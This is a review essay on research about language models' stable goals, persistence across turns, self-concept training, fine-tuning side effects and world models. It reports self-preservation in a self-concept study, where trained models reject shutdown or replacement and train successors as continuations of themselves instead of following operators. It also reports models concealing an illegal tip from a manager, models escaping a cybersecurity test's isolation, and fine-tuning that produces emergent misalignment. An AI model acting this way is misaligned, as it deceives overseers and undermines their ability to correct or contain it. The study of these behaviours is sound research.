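Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model could keep an unstated goal, which they regard as necessary for a believable persona. They had models secretly select one of ten items and answer questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had selected, so that the question could not affect the original conversation. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reported item changed at least once in every dialogue. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o's report changed on 43 per cent of turns.

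Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal goal. Shkolnikov's explanation, that the model had no goal to begin with, is simpler and fits the evidence better. Each question adds text that changes the model's state, and the model generates a new answer from that new state. Shkolnikov found similar changes when nobody had specified a choice, but almost none when the choice was in the context.

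Activations give some evidence about when a model's choice forms. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models that had two documents supporting different answers and based their reply on one of them. A direction in the activations of a Qwen model showed which document it was using, with a score of 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was this high only when the model was about to produce the answer itself. Probes at the end of the prompt or the start of the response were much weaker, so most of the choice seems to have formed as the model produced the answer.

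### A perfect predictor would not choose either

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied Bulls and Cows, a game in which a host picks a secret five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are 27,216 possible secrets, few enough for a computer to check after every answer which ones are still possible.

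A host in a number-guessing game can play without choosing a secret number. After each guess, it picks at random one of the numbers that fit all its earlier answers, and replies as if that number were the secret. It never contradicts itself, and its games follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host who chose a number at random before the first guess. In simulations, both kinds of game lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

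A perfect next-token predictor trained on honest games would behave like the host without a secret. The transcripts do not show the number until the end, so the best prediction at each turn comes from a belief state, which is the probability of each number that is still possible. The predictor's answers would therefore be coherent even though it had not committed to a number.

Real models are less reliable, and small failures add up. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated hosts that sometimes ignored the earlier answers. A host that took those answers into account on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games. A host that did so on 80 per cent of turns contradicted itself in 41 per cent of games.

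In five games played in November 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed each time to have picked a number. Its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns of every game. In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers. In the remaining game, it said it had forgotten the number.

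The simulated host that best matched these games took the earlier answers into account on only about 30 per cent of turns. This estimate is rough because it comes from five games, all played in Turkish on one account. But the contradictions themselves are certain, because anyone can check them in the published transcripts.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, where they can record a choice. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many services discard these workings after each turn, but newer Claude models keep them by default and OpenAI lets developers keep them.

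An interruption that adds text can do damage even when the model's workings are kept. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They first let a model solve a problem normally and recorded its workings. They then cut the workings off between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

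The mildest failures came when the experimenters closed the reasoning section and required an answer. Accuracy was generally higher the later they did this, as expected if partial reasoning is useful. But when they interrupted hard problems early, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they sometimes did this in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*.

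Telling the models to hurry worked well on easy problems. On harder ones, Qwen and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues call this early stopping *panic*, defined as ending the reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of the remaining space. The word describes the output and is not evidence of an emotion.

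Corrections to the problem reduced accuracy the most. In one example, a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and an update halfway through changes the minimum to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when such updates came late. In many failures, the model expressed doubt about the update and went back to the original problem, which Wu and colleagues call *self-doubt*. This was more common in mathematics, and rare in GPT-OSS.

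In these tests, the problem, the partial workings and the update were all still in the context, so the failures concern how the models used the text. The placement of the update may explain part of the effect. The experimenters put it inside the model's own output, where a user's message does not normally appear, although the initial instructions said that updates might come. The effect disappeared on the two easier mathematics sets when they added a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified the update. Putting the update in a separate user turn also improved results. Neither change fully removed the effect on harder tasks.

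When Wu and colleagues used a method that makes Qwen3-8B's reasoning very brief, its panic rate on competition mathematics rose from 3.8 to 13.1 per cent for interruptions 30 per cent of the way through. Larger models were not consistently better at handling requests to stop or hurry, though a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model handled updates much worse than the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Commercial models may behave differently, but the full test covers only open models because developers of commercial models do not let outsiders insert text into the models' native reasoning.

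### Long conversations, new wording and summaries

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model could stay consistent over a long conversation. GPT-4o had to think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game stopped early if no object fitted all the answers. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions in 13.5 per cent of 200 games.

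Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a hidden state, but their own control experiments suggest that this is only a small part of the problem. When they told the model at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, it still completed only 21 per cent of games. When they also supplied the correct rankings by weight, length and so on, it completed 27.5 per cent. The rest ended in contradiction, even though the model no longer had to remember the object and needed little knowledge of its own.

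The number of questions makes this less surprising. If the chance of a contradiction were 0.5 per cent at each question, 71 per cent of 250-question games would end in one. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might make far fewer mistakes per question. But the result shows that a model can contradict a fact that has been in its context throughout a conversation.

Changes of wording can have large effects too. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, a model played a trading system that had used an illegal tip and then had to report to a manager. The models were more inclined to conceal the tip if the manager did not already know about it. For Gemma, the difference was 59 percentage points when the question was framed positively, but only 8 points when it was framed negatively. For Qwen, the figures were 25 points and 1 point. An experimenter who used only one framing would misjudge how much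 the manager's knowledge mattered. Neither framing asked for a particular answer, unlike Allen and Peterson's requests for opposite conclusions about hospital prices.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, software has to remove or shorten part of it. Natangelo gives the example of a user who mentions a food allergy in the first session and asks for help planning meals in the fifth. If the allergy is no longer in the text the model receives, the model cannot recover it from its weights.

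If two different conversations produce the same summary, the model will be in the same state after both. This does no harm when the differences don't matter to anything that follows. But whoever writes the summary has to judge this in advance, and an allergy mentioned in a conversation about train times may look unimportant. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, conclude that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises and adds back its earlier text.

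### Weak and strong persistence

An agent may retrieve its instructions in pieces, as each becomes relevant. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, show how this can give a false impression of stability. They divide an agent's run into short windows, each covering several steps, and define two scores:

- **Weak persistence** is the share of windows in which every part of the agent's identity, such as its name, role or a constraint, is active at some step.
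- **Strong persistence** is the share of windows in which all the parts are active at the same step.

Suppose an agent buys shares for a client under three rules. It must avoid risky companies, spend no more than £1,000 and ask for approval before it buys. At the first step, the software retrieves only the risk rule, at the second only the spending limit, and at the third only the approval rule. The agent could state each rule correctly if asked at the right step. If every window follows this pattern, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. At the third step, the agent might ask for approval to spend £5,000 on a risky company, because nothing in its context forbids this.

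Strong persistence, as defined, is still not quite enough for safety. It requires all the rules to be active together at some step in the window, but the agent may act at a different step. If each window contains only the step at which the agent acts, the score measures whether all the rules are active at that step.

The definition also counts a rule as active if its text is in the context, but GPT-4o often contradicted itself even when the object was named at every step. By this definition, an agent that receives all its rules with every call has perfect strong persistence, even though it can still break them. The distinction is most useful for finding systems that never bring the relevant rules together, because improving the model could not fully compensate for that.

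### Training a model to describe what it is

A character can last longer than a secret number because it can be the same in every conversation, so the weights can store it. But "the same character" is hard to define for a model that runs as many copies. It is unclear whether the character ends when a conversation ends, when someone deletes the weights, or only when no model with the same goals remains.

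In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models to give different accounts of what "I" refers to: the weights, the running process with its context, the family of related models, the goal, or the preferences. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of five open models on each account, using 1,200 short dialogues per copy. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but not that it wanted to continue or should resist change.

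Hao and Ho then presented imaginary proposals and asked the models to choose a response. The table's first column of figures shows how much more often a model rejected a proposal to end the thing it had learned to identify with. The other columns show how often it agreed to be shut down and replaced, either by an identical deployment or by an unrelated model. All figures are averages over the five models.

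| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting its end | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no added account | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

The models' rejection rates fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons that involved something other than their trained "self", so they did not become more resistant to change in general. A model trained to identify with its weights usually objected to their deletion, but usually accepted a shutdown if an identical copy would continue elsewhere. A model trained to identify with its running process rejected both kinds of replacement, even though an identical copy given the same text would compute practically the same activations.

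When designing a new model, the original models chose to make it follow its human operator in 96 per cent of responses. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41 to 46 per cent, and often chose instead to train the new model as a continuation of themselves.

These results show that training a model on a description of itself can influence choices that the training never mentioned. The models may have learned from human writing that one resists one's own end, a step the training left out. But they made these choices in imaginary situations, mostly in response to single messages with fixed options, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They did not test whether the trained self-description would last through a long conversation or affect an agent's actions.

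### Does the continuity belong to the model or to the system?

An obvious response to the silent-number tests is to give the model a private notebook. Baldelli and colleagues tested several kinds of notebook with four open models, in Hangman and in a game where the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about the revealed secret and alternatives that also fitted the conversation. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed.

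| What the system keeps between turns | Hangman, range over four models | Patient game, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Standard memory systems that retrieve past information | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All the model's private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, model decides when to update them | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, program updates them every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

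The figures for private notes come from the version in which the model rewrites the whole note at each update. The standard memory systems failed because they mainly store what appears in the conversation, and the secret never appeared there. Keeping all the private reasoning worked much better, but used about ten times as much text as the notes.

Qwen3-32B passed 12 per cent of Hangman tests if it had to decide when to write in its private notebook, and 92 per cent if a program made it update the notebook every turn. Much of the gain in integrity therefore came from the program.

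Kocakir and Ugurdag propose moving even more of the work outside the model. In their design for Bulls and Cows, ordinary software picks the number, stores it where the model cannot read it and scores every guess. Before play begins, the software also publishes a code computed from the number, so the player can check afterwards that nobody changed the number. The model only passes on guesses and results. The game would stay consistent with almost any model, even if someone replaced the model halfway through.

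Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that such additions leave the model itself stateless, and Natangelo calls them retrieval rather than retention. Both descriptions are accurate, but the continuity is still real for a user, who deals with the whole system. The descriptions matter more when someone attributes a lasting goal or commitment to the model. Shkolnikov discusses an incident in which models escaped their intended isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into outside infrastructure. The models adapted over long periods, but the prompt supplied the goal, and the surrounding software kept the records and repeatedly called the models. Shkolnikov regards the incident as strong evidence of danger, but not of a malicious aim in the models themselves.

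Replacing one component at a time helps show where a commitment is kept. If it survives a change of model but not the loss of the notebook, it belongs mainly to the system. If it survives without the notebook, in a new conversation that does not mention it, it must be in the weights. Many cases will be mixed. In the patient game, the notebook could preserve the secret, but the model still had to keep it out of its replies. With the same program updating the same kind of notes, GPT-OSS-120B passed 96 per cent of tests, while Qwen3-32B passed only 18 per cent and had a strong tendency to reveal the illness in the conversation.

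## What does fine-tuning preserve and what does it disturb?

What a model stores in its weights survives an interruption or a new conversation, but further training can change it. Fine-tuning adjusts weights the model also uses for other tasks, and the standard loss measures error only on the new examples. If developers fine-tune a model on chemistry questions, the loss does not rise when its French gets worse.

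A simple approximation shows when this does harm. One small step of training on a new task changes the loss on an old task by about:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Each g is a gradient, the list of rates at which a loss rises as each weight increases, and η is the learning rate. Training on the new task improves performance on the old task if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposing directions. Ordinary fine-tuning bases its updates on g_new regardless of the direction of g_old.

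Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities. Earlier abilities can also drop sharply and then recover as training continues. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) calls this a stability gap.

### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

A worse score on an old task does not show what changed inside the network. Suppose a model has learned to track both the subject and the mood of a text, and developers then reward it only for naming the subject. Fine-tuning may **erase** the information about mood, so that nobody can read it from the activations. It may **reroute** the information, leaving it readable but no longer able to affect the model's decisions. Or it may **rescale** the information, which then remains readable and still affects decisions but accounts for a smaller share of the variation in the activations.

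*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) separated these outcomes in networks whose ideal belief states can be calculated. In the main experiment, a hidden process with two independent parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, generated six kinds of token, two for each of three classes. The task variable influenced the class of the next token, and the nuisance variable influenced which of that class's two tokens appeared. A good predictor therefore needed beliefs about both variables.

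They trained four-layer transformers and small recurrent networks to predict these sequences, until every network was within 0.0005 nats of the lowest possible loss. They then trained the networks to choose a token whenever a query marker appeared. The reward was 1 if the token's class matched the task variable and 0 otherwise, regardless of the nuisance variable.

After this second stage, Li and colleagues used a new linear probe to measure how much of the nuisance information was still decodable. They compared pairs of histories with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols to see how much that information affected the network's choice. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the nuisance information accounted for.

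Theory predicts that the outcome depends on whether training includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. With an anchor of strength β, the best policy is:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(q(a)/β)

Here π₀(a) is the original probability of token a, and q(a) is its expected reward. If two tokens have the same expected reward, the exponential term is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot change. In this experiment the ratio depended on the nuisance variable, so an anchored network had to keep using that variable. Supervised fine-tuning did not require this, because the example answers did not depend on the nuisance variable.

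The table gives results for the transformers, as a share of each network's value before the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Decodable, affects next token | Decodable, affects only later tokens | Effect on decisions | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, strong anchor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement or preference learning, weak anchor | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
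| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised, ten times longer, strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly rerouted the nuisance information, while anchored training rescaled it. This difference was not detectable from the task score, since supervised fine-tuning and strongly anchored reinforcement learning earned almost the same reward (0.693 and 0.691). Training erased information almost completely only after 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Even then, it erased only information that neither the reward nor the next token depended on.

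Information that a probe can still decode after fine-tuning may be of little help in learning a new task. Li and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new linear readout to predict the nuisance variable. This took 154 to 244 steps with the original networks and 233 to 432 after anchored training, but 2,000 steps were not enough after supervised fine-tuning. In one case, a probe could still recover the information with an R² of 0.93, yet the readout learned no faster than it did from an untrained network.

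The evidence from real language models is narrower. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions as the models read artificial sequences. The best probe's R² for the belief state changed by at most 0.05. They also trained two of the base models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the class of a letter. With a strong anchor, the models' preferences between equally rewarded letters returned to their original strength. Without one, those preferences became ten to twenty times stronger. The small transformers had instead settled on one token per class whatever the history, and Li and colleagues could not explain the difference. They did not test post-training on natural tasks.

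### How much do language models forget?

Current language models still forget old skills when fine-tuned, and how much they forget depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They then tested the versions on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach a similar level in the new skill only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in the models trained on mathematics.

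The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)]

Suppose the original model gives each of two correct answers a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The model is just as accurate, but the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is 0.51 nats. Across the language model experiments, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

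A small image network, where the same relationship accounted for 96 per cent, allowed a more direct test of the explanation. The network had learned to recognise digits and clothes, and was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for any even image, so many sets of labels were equally good. Supervised training on the labels closest to the network's existing answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it leads to, not from the use of rewards.

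Reinforcement learning usually leads to answers close to the original model's because the model learns from text it has generated itself, known as on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models, and traced this to the on-policy data rather than to an explicit KL penalty. Such a penalty may still matter for finer distinctions, since Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without one changed the balance between equally good answers.

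*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence on the new task did not fully predict forgetting in a Qwen model of the same size, and that supervised fine-tuning damaged more of the model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning can also cause catastrophic forgetting. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that also learns from older data, and in which the same model has to follow several kinds of instruction. Every training run eventually ended in catastrophic forgetting, with the score falling to zero.

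### Rehearsing old material

The most direct remedy is rehearsal, also called replay, which mixes old material into the new training data so that the loss covers both. The developers of Jupiter-N, a fine-tuned version of the open model Nemotron 3 Super, used examples from the original model's training data and new answers that the original model generated. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) notes that generated examples can target the abilities developers most want to keep. They also help when the original data are unavailable. But Meinert and colleagues point out that rehearsing everything a model has learned would need ever more storage and computation.

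Li and colleagues' experiments show that continuing to train a network on its original task protects the use of information for that task, but not necessarily other uses of the same information. In some runs, they kept training the networks on next-token prediction during the second stage. Without this rehearsal, the recurrent networks' use of nuisance information that matters for later tokens fell to between 1 and 9 per cent of its original level in their predictions. With rehearsal, the figure was 83 to 88 per cent. Yet when they added the same rehearsal to unanchored reinforcement learning in transformers, all 12 still settled on one token per class at the query marker. Transformers, unlike recurrent networks, can compute their predictions and their choices separately.

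### When a narrow lesson changes behaviour everywhere

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of disturbance, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

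Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the difference seems to come from what the examples imply about the person or assistant writing them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also caused it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but not by training them on correct advice about the same subjects. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training were about as susceptible as those with it, so the effect cannot simply be a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers produced it too. A reward gives the model much less information about how to behave than thousands of written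 examples do, which suggests the model already contained something close to the broader behaviour.

Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious or careless character lowers the fine-tuning loss by making bad code more likely, but it also makes that character's other behaviour more likely.

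Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning and whether the effect depends on it. The model processed identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to define a small set of "persona" directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects.

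When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have blocked any unreliable character, not just the spread of misalignment from one subject to others. The original model had already been through post-training, so the experiment does not show that prediction alone created these directions.

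Nadaf's own test of the insecure code also weakens the argument about intent. The first training step moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational framing. After 375 steps, however, the rates of misaligned answers were 1.8 to 5.2 per cent without the framing and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with it, the reverse of the original result.

According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minegishi and colleagues attribute the effect to superposition, in which features share directions, so strengthening one can strengthen others. This rival explanation does not need characters, but it may be compatible with the persona account. Features could overlap because they often occur together in text about the same kind of character.

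### How easily can training reverse it?

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice was more likely than the one trained on secure code to keep writing insecure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to undo than the insecure coding.

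Some evidence of quick recovery from misalignment is misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment and even to protect it against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make a restored model misaligned again.

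The underlying disposition may also remain when rates of misaligned behaviour are low. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, but about 97 per cent of the structure formed again within the space the edit had cleared. An intervention no larger than the one needed before the edit brought the misaligned behaviour back.

### Fragile, or coherent enough to shift as a whole?

Emergent misalignment suggests that many of a model's behaviours depend on shared structure, the opposite of the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues described, although it looks like evidence of a fragile organisation. A few thousand examples on one subject can change how a model answers questions about others. If behaviour in each subject depended on separate mechanisms, training on bad code would probably make the model's coding worse without changing its advice on relationships.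 Good health advice also quickly repaired a model trained on bad code, which is further evidence of shared structure.

The shared structure seems to be looser than a single character, however. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They removed test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, and scored each behaviour by how much of the possible increase had occurred:

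Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r and r′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.5. Average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The averages were near zero for models trained on matching harmless answers. Both extremes warrant caution because the fine-tuning method left part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, and Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability.

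Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, which suggests that no single character controls everything they do. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2. Among Wang and colleagues' features, the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm could produce more factual errors.

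The two readings are therefore compatible. Behaviours that share a structure can be consistent with each other, but disturbing that structure then affects more of them. In the terms used here, these models' dispositions are partly coherent but have low integrity under changes to their weights. The shift is also incomplete. In the original experiment, four in five of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned, even on the eight selected questions.

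### Does a better world model help later training?

Fine-tuning can also build on what a model has already learned. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. Each transformer learned to predict the moves of a shortest solution to a scrambled cube. Some also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either beforehand or at the same time.

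This extra training made the cube's state easier to decode. When the experimenters edited the activations to represent a different cube, the networks with extra training were also more likely to choose a good move for that cube. The experimenters then trained all the networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving the cube. The table gives the share of full-size cubes that they solved in at most three more moves than necessary.

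| What the network learned to predict | First half of data | More fine-tuning on second half | Reinforcement learning on second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Cube states, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Cube states and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The networks that had learned the cube's states performed better before reinforcement learning and gained about twice as much from it. Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 networks for each size of cube, with different amounts of state prediction. Probe accuracy correlated with the gain from reinforcement learning at 0.80 for the small cube, but only 0.35 for the full-size one. The correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when the researchers left out the seven networks with the lowest probe scores. Some of those networks solved almost no small cubes, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes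 to reward.

This is good evidence that learning to track states can help later training, at least in a world with simple, fixed rules. It is weaker evidence that the quality of the world model caused the gain, because more state prediction could improve both the probe's accuracy and other useful features. The better networks also needed correct labels for every square, which ordinary text does not supply. With a fixed amount of data and long training, the best results came from using about an eighth of the data for state prediction, so more was not always better.

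### Does prediction loss forecast the outcome?

In the most controlled test, prediction loss before fine-tuning did not predict the outcome. All of Li and colleagues' networks began within 0.0005 nats of the lowest possible loss, yet they kept between 6 and 100 per cent of their use of the nuisance information, depending on how they were fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning could also affect networks differently. In a version where the task and nuisance variables were mixed, three networks went through the same unanchored reinforcement learning, with six random seeds each. One roughly doubled the strength of its preferences between equally rewarded tokens, while the other two shifted towards particular tokens regardless of the history. The results depended much more on the network than on the seed, so the networks must have differed in some way that their loss did not reflect.

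Larger differences in loss may still be informative. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models and more training data reduce forgetting. Both also usually lower prediction loss. Emergent misalignment shows little sign of such a trend. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between it and model size, and scores were close within model families. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.236 and 0.197, and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion scored 0.217 and 0.220.

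The loss on the fine-tuning data is a better guide to misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models usually became more misaligned on other subjects as they got better at predicting the harmful examples. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the examples as well but was clearly less misaligned. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in how harmful its answers were afterwards.

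## Do stronger models or other training objectives produce more coherent world models?

Most of the coherence tests so far used small networks or older language models, so some of the failures may be weak evidence about current models. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

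Memorised passages cannot explain new results like these, and neither can prediction alone, because the systems also rely on post-training, long reasoning, tools and many attempts. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one such effort from August. An unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, but it raised the proven minimum share that do. According to Anthropic, the model's first 650 ideas failed. It then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, which ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks.

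A reliable checker can turn occasional success into a dependable result. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of being right, 300 attempts will include a correct one about 95 per cent of the time. The resulting proof is as certain as any other, but it does not show that the model reasons coherently on every attempt.

Much ordinary work has no such checker, so it matters more there whether a single attempt is coherent. Researchers have to test that directly.

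### One maze, two descriptions

A model with a coherent map of a maze should give the same route whichever format the maze is written in. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models 50 mazes of each size from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 squares and asked for the shortest route. One format listed every pair of connected squares. The other drew the maze in rows of characters, with "#" for a wall. The table gives the share of correct routes when the models were prompted to reason step by step.

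| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, drawing | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models use methods tied to a format instead of an abstract map. Three of the four models fit that conclusion, but GPT-5-mini did about equally badly in both formats. Changing the prompt could also reverse which format a model did better with. Without the instruction to reason, Gemini solved 8 per cent of the smallest mazes from a list and 34 per cent from a drawing.

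The scores on drawings may reflect the test more than the models' abilities. A route counted as correct only if it exactly matched one reference route, although the mazes contained loops and could have several shortest routes. The four models' best scores on drawings across all the prompts without worked examples were also suspiciously similar, at 30 to 38 per cent for the smallest mazes and 10 to 14 per cent for the largest. A flaw in the test could have limited all four. The drawing used in the paper to illustrate the format has no open route to its exit, though it may not come from the test set.

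In a second task, the models answered four questions about distances in one maze, the last identical to the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the repeated answer from scratch, while Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. The paper treats the recalculation as a failure to build up spatial knowledge, but repeating a calculation is not incoherent if the answer stays the same.

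### Pulleys that are not connected

A model's explanation may also be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, showed models drawings of pulley systems and asked about mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system multiplies a pull. Given one drawing of a working system and one of unconnected parts, the models chose the working system 84 per cent of the time on average. But they typically explained their answers as if both systems were connected.

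Robertson and Wolff infer that the models have an internal model of the pulleys that their explanations do not use. A simpler possibility is that the working system looked more like textbook diagrams. The models' answers depended on the number of ropes and pulleys and not on irrelevant details such as the ceiling height, which supports Robertson and Wolff's inference. But their exact estimates of mechanical advantage were only slightly better than chance, so any internal model they had was rough.

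### Language models as simulators

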